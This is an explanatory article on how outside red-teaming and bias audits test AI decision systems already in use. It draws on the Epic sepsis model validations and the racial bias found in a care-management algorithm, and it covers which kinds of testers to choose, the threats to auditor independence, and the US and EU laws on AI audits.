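# External red-teaming and bias audits of AI systems in use: who should conduct them and how independence is secured

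## What these tests are and why they are run on systems in use

External red-teaming and bias auditing are two ways for outsiders to test an artificial intelligence (AI) system that an organisation already uses to make or inform decisions about people. Employers use such systems to rank job applicants, lenders to score borrowers, hospitals to identify the patients who need attention soonest, benefits agencies to choose which claims to check, and police forces to decide whom to stop. The people affected often do not know that software was involved.

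Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail or do harm. The term comes from military exercises, in which a red team plays the enemy. A bias audit measures, against a stated standard, how a system's results or errors differ between groups of people. Auditors call it differential performance when a system treats one group less accurately or less favourably than another.

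An invented hiring case shows how the two tests differ. An employer gets 10,000 applications a year and uses a screening system to choose which ones a recruiter reads. A red-teamer spends a week trying to make the system fail. She rewrites one strong CV dozens of ways and finds that its score drops sharply whenever a career gap is labelled "maternity leave". One example is enough to prove that the fault exists, but the employer still doesn't know whether anyone missed out on a job because of it last year. Six applicants might have had such a gap, or six hundred.

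A bias auditor starts from the year's records instead. Of 6,000 men who applied, 1,800 reached a recruiter, or 30%. Of 4,000 women, 960 did, or 24%, which is four-fifths of the men's rate (auditors call this fraction the impact ratio). The employer now knows how big the difference is and whom it disadvantages, but not why it arises. The maternity-leave penalty might account for all of it or hardly any. Even if the two rates had been equal, the penalty could still be there, offset by some advantage for other women.

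### Who tests whom

The developer is the organisation that builds a system, and the deployer is the one that uses it to make or inform decisions. A bank that writes its own credit model is both. More often, a hospital or an employer buys the system from a vendor, who knows how the software works, and the customer sees what happens to the people it scores. The auditee is the organisation whose system is being tested.

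In a first-party audit, the auditee tests itself. In a second-party audit, it hires an outsider to do the testing, and in a third-party audit, the outsider has no contract with the auditee. These terms are used loosely, though. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, uses "third-party" for any assessor from outside the developer or deployer, paid or unpaid. The narrower sense is more useful to someone commissioning an audit because it separates auditors the auditee pays from those it doesn't. Payment bears directly on independence, which is freedom from ties or pressures that could change what an auditor finds or reports.

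An organisation that tests its own system has ready access to its own material. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency (NTIA), rates internal evaluations as more mature and robust than independent ones. But the agency also judges them unlikely to be sufficient, since organisations may be lenient when they assess their own work. Using an outside tester does not guarantee a useful test either. CDT cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring tools, which appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

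### The Epic sepsis model

The version of a system that an outsider tests matters as much as the choice of outsider. A prototype is a version tested before use, usually on prepared data and without the surrounding workflow. A production system is the software in real use, including its settings, data feeds and thresholds (the scores at which it raises an alert or turns an applicant down), together with the people who act on its output. Good results from a prototype are weak evidence about the production system, as the example of a hospital tool shows.

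In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells records software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic had built and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

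*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every fifteen minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model generated alerts on 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About one alert in eight was correct. The model also added little to what doctors were already doing, since it identified only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

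Neither side had miscalculated. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. A model can do well on that test by reflecting what doctors already know. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened and used a definition closer to that of US health authorities. Singh objected that Epic's definition was of little use to a hospital or a patient, though he did not accuse the company of a faulty analysis. A buyer could not spot this problem from the "0.83" on an information sheet.

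### Why results do not carry over

The definition of sepsis was only part of the problem. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside validations. Patients differ from hospital to hospital, and the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

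A threshold that works at one hospital may also not suit another. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the second version of Epic's model over 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and calculated the cut-off that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each. On a scale of 0 to 100, it was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more cases even with no fault in the software.

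Vendor updates are another difficulty, as with that second version. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic released it in November 2022 with a different kind of statistical model that trains on each hospital's own records. A hospital can therefore learn little about the second version from tests of the first, and two hospitals using the same version are in effect running different models.

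Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the update helped, measuring AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same encounters. But with the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients the new version flagged did not have sepsis. The researchers also had to exclude 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, because those patients met the criteria within an hour and without a blood count, and Epic advises against relying on scores that early. All four health systems had tuned the model locally, so the results don't show how well it would perform untuned. According to Epic, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

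The effects of a system also depend on how staff respond to its output. At the Senate Finance Committee's February 2024 hearing, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, the health-policy scholar Michelle Mello described an insurer that used a conventional, non-AI algorithm to deny care. Humans reviewed the denials but spent an average of only 1.2 seconds on each. A test of the software alone would miss that, and it would also miss the opposite habit, in which a nurse who has responded to seven false alarms ignores the eighth.

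Past decisions also affect the data. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as septic only if a clinician had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders and so help its own prediction count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledged this, but were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates did not rise after the new version went live. The same definition excludes anyone whose sepsis went untreated. Their fairness audit found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from differing rates of sepsis. But if clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group than in another, an audit that relies on treatment records will not detect it.

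All this is a reason to test at each site, which is expensive. Mark Sendak of Duke University told the Senate Finance Committee that outside validation on a computer is necessary but not sufficient, and that every health-care organisation must be able to govern its own AI. Senator Bill Cassidy answered that a small rural hospital was not going to do it. Cassidy is probably right about small hospitals, but that seems a reason for them to get outside help rather than skip the test.

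### A system that worked as designed

A system can be accurate on live data and still treat one group worse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's Optum division.

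The researchers had access that outsiders seldom get. They could see the scores, the data behind them, the quantity that the algorithm was built to predict, and the patients' later health records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile of risk and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for a decision. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

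The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted how much a patient would cost in the coming year, and was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked the predictions against cost would have passed the algorithm. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the cost gap to barriers such as transport and working hours, and to mistrust or bias in the patients' dealings with doctors.

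Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. Their share rose to 46.5% in a simulation, though no product achieved that figure. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. When the team trained a new model to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of the highest-risk group, compared with 14.1% for a model trained the same way to predict cost.

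The researchers then took the findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and got the same result. Together they tested a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. That figure is the better guide to what a repair could achieve, although it too comes from stored records rather than a working hospital.

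Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been picked at random. By Obermeyer and colleagues' own statistics, a gap this size could easily be due to chance, though they interpret it as doctors correcting a small part of the bias. A deployer that relies on its staff to catch a system's errors should want someone to measure how well they do it.

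In October 2019 New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do", the Star Tribune reported. The researchers and the manufacturer had hoped to include an improved version in a later release. More than four years later, Obermeyer (2024) stated in his written testimony to the Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. He told the senators it was unclear whether the algorithm UnitedHealth had been questioned about was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash*.

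Neither investigation fits the party labels neatly. The 2021 sepsis team tested another company's product, but worked for the university whose hospitals used it. Obermeyer's team took no money from the manufacturer and had no contact with it until the analysis was complete, but depended on a hospital for the records. Both teams came from outside the developer and had the deployer's cooperation. An auditor without that cooperation has to infer what a system does from what can be observed externally.

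### The order of the work

A full audit runs through these stages:

1. Choose who will test the system, and check their ties to the developer and the deployer.
2. Settle who appoints them and who pays.
3. Agree the scope, the access and a way to prove that they tested the live system.
4. Red-team it.
5. Measure differences between groups from live records, estimating group membership where nobody recorded it.
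6. Use matched pairs or controlled samples for questions that the records cannot answer.
7. Publish the results, fix the faults and enforce the duty to audit.

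## Who should do the testing

The people with the most access to a system usually have the most to lose from a bad result. A hospital's data team can pull last year's alerts in an afternoon, but it works for the executives who bought the software. A reporter is independent of those executives but may never obtain any records. Choosing a tester mostly means deciding whether to accept less independence or less access, or pairing testers whose weaknesses differ.

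### Testers inside the organisation or in its pay

A deployer's internal team has access to the live records, the thresholds and the staff who act on the scores, and a developer's has access to the code and the training data. CDT (2025) places self-assessment at the low end of independence, but credits it with being thorough and leaving documents that others can examine later. NTIA likewise expects many independent evaluations to start from self-assessments. If nobody has done one, an outside tester will probably spend the first part of the paid time learning what the system is.

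Internal teams are likely to miss assumptions they share with their colleagues. The manufacturer of the care-management algorithm had all the records it needed to find the bias in its scores, but confirmed the bias only after academics pointed it out. An internal team also answers to the managers whose product or purchase it is judging.

A specialist audit firm knows how to measure bias against a legal standard, and it has usually seen other clients' systems, which helps it recognise an odd result. But it answers mainly to the client that pays it, and it can examine only what its contract allows, so it can miss problems outside the agreed scope. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells such assessments, warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system.

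Accounting firms know how to gather evidence that an organisation follows its own procedures, while technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them. Desai argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Some accountants are trying to combine the two kinds of expertise. The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, has joined with AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself). Their offering pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter.

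Accountants' habits can mislead them when they test a credit score for bias. An accountant can confirm that a bank reviews its lending model every quarter, with signed minutes, without learning whether the review would detect a model that turned down too many women. However, accountants answer to licensing bodies as well as to clients, which few other AI testers do.

### Testers with no stake in the system

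Academics have the time and training to ask whether a system measures the right thing, and university researchers carried out both of the investigations described earlier. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* says outside evaluators are valuable because they are independent of company interests and have a range of expertise, and it reports calls to protect them legally. But academic audits can be slow. The care-management study used records that were years old when it was published, and Epic released a new version of its sepsis model the year after the first Michigan study. Academics also answer to universities, funders and journals, and journals have little reason to publish the same audit every year.

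Civil society groups and journalists usually have to work from documents, complaints and what they can observe from outside, but they can still find out a lot. In 2016 ProPublica reporters used a public-records request to obtain the risk scores of thousands of people arrested in one Florida county, and compared the scores with later arrests. The Star Tribune named the product that the academics had left anonymous in their paper on the care-management algorithm. These testers can choose systems that nobody would pay them to examine, but they are likely to miss harms that leave no records and produce no complaints. Civil society groups answer to donors or members, and journalists answer to editors and readers.

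Regulators can demand information that other testers have to request, as New York's did with UnitedHealth, and their cases sometimes end with a court-approved monitor inside the company. They know more about the law than about the software, and they tend to hear about a system only when someone complains. They answer to the courts and to elected governments, so a change of government can end an inquiry.

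A public laboratory can run rival products under identical conditions, which no customer can do. But a laboratory that runs a vendor's software on its own test data is in effect testing a prototype, because it does not see, for example, the threshold a hospital sets or whether nurses ignore repeated alarms. The laboratory also answers to the government that funds it and often depends on vendors to submit their products.

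People affected by a system know things that its logs don't record. A woman who has returned from maternity leave, for example, can tell an auditor to test how a hiring system treats career gaps before anyone else has thought of it. But she sees only her own rejection, so she cannot tell whether a man with the same history got an interview. Although she is independent of the employer, she cannot make it act on what she knows.

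| Purpose | First choice | Pair with |
|---|---|---|
| Notice faults soon after an update or a change of settings | Internal team | An outsider who checks the team's definitions |
| Measure group differences against a standard set by law or contract | Specialist audit firm | People affected, who may know of harms that the standard leaves out |
| Confirm that staff follow stated controls and keep records | Accounting firm | A technical tester |
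| Find out whether the system predicts the right thing | Academics with the deployer's records | An internal team that repeats the analysis later |
| Examine a system whose owner will not cooperate | Journalists or civil society groups | A regulator that can demand the records |
| Force an organisation to produce evidence | Regulator | Technical experts on contract to the regulator |
| Compare rival products before buying one | Public laboratory | An internal team that tests the chosen product on site |
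| Decide which harms to look for | People affected | Any tester who has the records |

An employer or lender with money for one audit should probably spend most of it on a specialist firm. It should also pay some of the people its system has turned down to comment on the audit's scope before anyone signs it, and have its own staff assemble the records before the firm starts work.

### Who is available

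Governments have called for outside assessment faster than they have settled who can do it. A White House accord of 29 September 2026 asks AI companies to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai notes that it does not define who qualifies. Illinois has ordered audits of AI developers, but the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the auditors "a profession that does not exist". California has just passed laws on auditor standards and an auditor registry, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

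External AI testing is a young field. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by DSIT, identifies problems in the market with quality, skills, access to information and innovation. There appear to be no published market shares for AI auditing, so it is hard to say how concentrated the market is.

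There is some evidence that money and people in AI evaluation are concentrated. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their charitable foundations and the movement of staff. He is criticising organisations that evaluate AI companies' models. A firm that audits a regional bank's credit scores may have none of these ties, but a buyer should not assume that two auditors with different names have different backers.

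*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed study of that question. It distinguishes two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that the test depends on. The researchers searched public documents for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025 and found twelve that met their criteria. Three of the researchers coded every project separately and settled their disagreements by discussion.

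African teams designed the tests in six of the projects that ran models or benchmarks. Four of those teams relied on company credits or model access that they did not control, and the researchers rated them partially independent at most. The other two had their own resources and were rated highly independent. Sunbird AI in Uganda had a foundation grant, and a South African university group used its own hardware, some rented cloud computing and volunteers.

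Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions account for part of this result, because the ability to run and repeat a test is treated as part of independence. The definitions also count a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls. Bak-Coleman would presumably object to this, since much of his complaint is about donors. Because there are so few projects, Adan and colleagues call the result a documented pattern, not a statistical finding.

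Scarce computing is only part of the explanation. A study led from Barcelona used fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Its African co-authors collected images but had no role in design or analysis. The problem also affects richer countries. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint exercises by a network of ten AI safety institutes, most of them in high-income countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises, though the records can't show whether either country wanted to.

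A bias audit of a hiring or lending system usually needs little computing, but it does need records, which the deployer or the vendor holds. An audit firm that writes its own test plan but has to wait for the vendor to send the data has design authority without infrastructure authority. If the African pattern carries over, that firm is only partly independent, however good its plan. Continuity is also a problem, because all twelve African projects ran on temporary resources, and a production system keeps changing after the grant or contract ends.

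### Should the law require outside audits?

Business groups object mainly that the standards do not exist yet. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records comments from the human-resources group HRPA, which wrote that there are no mature, accepted standards for evaluating bias in AI, and from the technology association TechNet, which called a mandate premature. The California Chamber of Commerce made the same objection in July 2025 to a bill that would only have registered auditors. It argued that a registry without standards would encourage questionable audits and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing.

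The Epic sepsis model is good evidence for this objection, because its test results depended heavily on whose definition of sepsis the tester used. An auditor who adopted Epic's definition could have done honest, competent work and passed the model. If the law had required that audit, hospitals would have had an official reason to stop looking for problems. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which supports outside assessment, also acknowledges that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

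Supporters compare AI audits to financial audits. At the California hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition argued that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. The comparison is imperfect because accountants check figures against detailed rules that many companies share, and AI has no equivalent. But accounting did not begin with such rules either. In 1933, the US Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies selling shares to the public, but the profession did not adopt its first general auditing standards until the late 1940s. The demand for audits probably helped produce those standards.

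A better argument for mandatory testing is that an organisation that suspects a bad result has the least reason to order a test. One commenter, Protofect, told NTIA that companies have few incentives to commission outside audits unless the law or their customers demand it. Another, Farley, expected market incentives to favour lax audits if they had any effect at all. Obermeyer's account of the health algorithms fits this view. He says many stayed in use for years after his team had found them biased.

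The sides also disagree about cost. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre estimated that an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Certification Working Group replied that audits cost little compared with developing a system. That may be true for a developer, but a small employer that rents a screening tool has no development budget to compare the fee with. Commenters suggested ways to lower the price, such as building on internal assessments and letting auditors run specific queries on the data instead of obtaining all of it.

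Some proposals stop short of requiring outside testing. The software industry group BSA favoured compulsory impact assessments, which organisations would write themselves. According to NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations*, PwC recommended that companies disclose any outside assurance or say they had none. PwC sells assurance and so stands to gain from this rule, but the rule would cost little and give buyers useful information.

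CDT supports outside assessment conditionally and lists eight factors needed to make it effective. In the article cited earlier, it also warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

The lack of standards is a persuasive argument against requiring auditors to certify that a system is fair, but a much weaker one against requiring an outsider to count how many men and women it selects, which takes arithmetic and honest records. Yet New York City's law on hiring tools suggests that a narrow audit requirement can do little to change employers' behaviour. NTIA supports required evaluations "where warranted", and the obvious place to start is with decisions that can deprive someone of a job, a home or medical treatment.

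### Where the law leaves the choice open

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The provider (the Act's term for the developer) assesses most of them itself. The main exception is biometric systems such as facial recognition, for which the provider must use an outside body unless it has fully applied the EU's common technical standards.

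A completed conformity assessment therefore does not prove that an outsider tested the system. The assessment also takes place before the system is in use, so it cannot replace a test of the production system. Most buyers will not see one soon. The National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit. For systems embedded in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

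Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers to carry out annual impact assessments, but in May 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with a law that requires none. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the legislature removed the assessments, deployers' risk-management programmes, reports to the attorney general, and the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* confirms that the impact assessments and the duty of care were removed.

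The new duties start on 1 January 2027 and concern information and appeals. Developers must give deployers documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations, and tell them about material updates. Both must keep records for at least three years, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Those records may include version numbers and change logs, which a later auditor would need.

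Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), when a system materially influences a decision against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer. People who each know of only one refusal could use those details to discover that the same software had contributed to all their refusals.

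They can also request human review, as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. A reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a denial would not meet these requirements, and an auditor could check for reviews that short.

The attorney general's detailed rules were still in draft in October 2026. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Crenshaw objected that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted, but Crenshaw considered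 this too vague to plan around.

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer systems. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only where software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They do not cover a system if a person who understands its output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

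A covered business must assess the risks of such a system before using it for a significant decision and give the report to the state's privacy agency or attorney general on demand, according to FPF's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025). From April 2028, businesses must also submit assessments to the agency, as Mondaq's *CPPA Adopts ADMT Cybersecurity and Risk Assessment Regulations* reports. The business itself conducts these assessments, which weigh privacy risks against benefits. The independent audits that the rules require cover cybersecurity, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*.

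An exemption in California's rules on automated decisions may create demand for bias audits. Businesses must normally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. Zweifel-Keegan notes that this requirement does not apply to a tool used only to assess an applicant's ability to perform, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants the exemption will need evidence that its tool qualifies, and must decide whose evidence a court or regulator would believe.

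## What makes an auditor independent

A court or regulator that receives a bias audit will want to know what the auditor stood to lose by reporting a bad result. Accountants have long classified threats to independence, including self-interest, self-review, familiarity and intimidation. All of these arise in AI audits, as does dependence on the auditee for access or future work. Accountants usually count this dependence as a kind of self-interest, but it can persist even if the auditor owns no shares in the auditee and accepts no bonuses.

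### How auditors lose their independence

A financial stake is the easiest threat to recognise. If a partner in an audit firm owns shares in the company that sells a hiring tool, and her report shows that the tool rejects older applicants far more often than younger ones, the vendor may lose customers and her shares may lose value. An auditor also loses money by reporting a problem if the client pays the fee only for a clean result.

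Experts on the most advanced AI models commonly hold shares in the companies that build them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that excluding everyone with such shares could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar the lead auditor from holding shares in the audited company and have the rest of the team declare theirs. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in how strict these rules are. Indirect stakes are harder to avoid, since anyone whose pension follows a stock index may own a little of several AI companies.

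An auditor who helped build a system is badly placed to judge it. A consultancy that sets a lender's approval threshold and later audits the lender's refusals is reviewing its own work. If the threshold shuts out too many applicants from one ethnic group, the consultancy has to report its own mistake to the client that paid for it. A milder version of the problem arises in repeat audits, when an auditor suggests a remedy, the client adopts it, and the same auditor measures a year later whether it worked.

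Familiarity can compromise an auditor's independence even when no money is involved. After five years of visits to the same hospital, an auditor knows the data team and likes them. When they tell him that a server fault wiped out 300 patient records, he records the explanation without checking it, whereas a newcomer might have asked for the server logs. An auditor who used to work for the auditee, or hopes to, has similar reasons to accept what he hears.

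The usual remedy is a cooling-off period between jobs at an auditor and an auditee. Where that would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of the auditee work only as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. They concede that a lead auditor could then become a front for the subcontractor who does the real work. Partly for this reason, they want lead auditors to sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

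Legal threats can intimidate an auditor into weakening a report. For example, the contractor that runs a benefits agency's fraud-detection system might tell an auditor that publishing the system's false-alarm rate would breach a confidentiality clause. Even if the auditor thinks the claim is baseless, they may remove the number because a small firm can't afford to fight the claim in court. A client can also withhold the last instalment of the fee until the auditor makes the wording more favourable.

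Dependence on the organisation being audited is probably the hardest threat to remove. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor whose fee is fixed in advance may still believe that next year's contract, or continued access, depends on a favourable report. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Small firms may struggle to stay under that limit, because a firm with six equal clients gets almost 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues think auditors of the most advanced models may need a higher limit because they have so few possible clients. Auditors of hiring or lending systems have many more, so a buyer has less reason to accept a higher limit for them.

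Unpaid auditors can be dependent too. A hospital that dislikes one academic paper can refuse to supply data for the next.

Some supporters of outside audits expect reputation to keep auditors honest. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. The example also weakens the argument, because Andersen approved the books despite having one of the best reputations in its profession.

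### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if her ties do not change what she finds or reports. She is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew about those ties would have no cause to doubt her.

An auditor with ties to an organisation can still judge its system impartially. The Michigan researchers published a damning result about the sepsis model their own hospitals used. It is harder to spot an auditor who has no ties but still lacks impartiality. He may pass a bad system because he hates arguments or wants to finish quickly.

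Written rules mostly cover the appearance of independence, which can be checked from facts such as shareholdings, because nobody can inspect an auditor's motives. This makes the rules enforceable but rather crude. They can exclude an honest expert who owns a few old shares and admit a firm that declares no conflicts but tells clients what they want to hear. A buyer should therefore also look for signs of independence in fact. The best available is probably a record of publishing findings that clients disliked, which is stronger evidence than a declaration of interests.

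### The written tests

Few existing tests of auditor independence apply to an ordinary bias audit. New York City's does, because it defines who may audit a hiring tool under the city's 2021 law. Most of the others come from related fields, but a buyer can copy their terms into a contract.

California's governor signed two bills into law in September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI systems. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary, and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that no company has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. The state has until January 2028 to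 write the criteria for designation.

AB 1405 has more force. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering with the state, according to the text of the law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. This may include an audit that an employer commissions to show compliance with discrimination law, though the wording is ambiguous.

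In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they examine how developers with annual revenue above $500 million manage catastrophic risks, but they do not cover a bank that buys a credit model.

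The other tests of independence come from standards bodies and the EU. AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for outsiders who test AI models. ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo yearly audits, which cover the risks from their recommendation algorithms.

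| Test | Main conditions | Threats left open |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's rules on hiring tools | The auditor must be capable of impartial judgement and must never have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit it may not have an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either | Repeat business, jobs straight after the audit, long familiarity, intimidation |
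| SB 813, California | The assessed party may pay market rates, but not on terms tied to the result. The state must consider whether the auditor manages conflicts of interest and is free of operational or management dependence on that party | Self-review, familiarity and repeat business, unless the state's criteria deal with them |
| AB 1405, California | The auditor may not have interests likely to impair its independence or audit its own work. Individuals may not discuss jobs with the auditee during the audit, or take part if they worked on the audited subject for the auditee in the past 12 months | Repeat business, jobs straight after the audit, long familiarity, intimidation by the auditee |
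| Illinois act | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The report must state any conflicts of interest | Self-review, familiarity, repeat business, intimidation |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and choose their own methods. Payment may not depend on the result | Ties that the evaluator discloses but keeps, dependence on future access |
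| ISO/IEC 42006 | It builds on a general standard that bars certifiers from management-system consultancy and makes staff wait two years before auditing a client they advised | Repeat business |
| Article 37, EU Digital Services Act | Fees may not depend on the result. The auditor may not do related non-audit work for 12 months before or after, or audit the same platform for more than ten years running. The platform may not unduly influence the audit | Repeat business for up to ten years, staff who change sides |

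All seven allow the auditee to pay the auditor, and none appears to limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. They deal best with obvious conflicts of interest, such as shareholdings and success fees, and worst with the auditor's hope of being hired again.

California weakened its rules on auditors working for the companies they audit before AB 1405 became law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with an auditee for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The committee said the bans were meant to prevent collusion. The enacted law drops the ban on later employment, so an auditor can seek a job with a client immediately after signing a favourable report. The ban on earlier employment now applies only to individuals who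 had a material role in the subject of the audit, so a firm can use someone who left the auditee's sales team last month.

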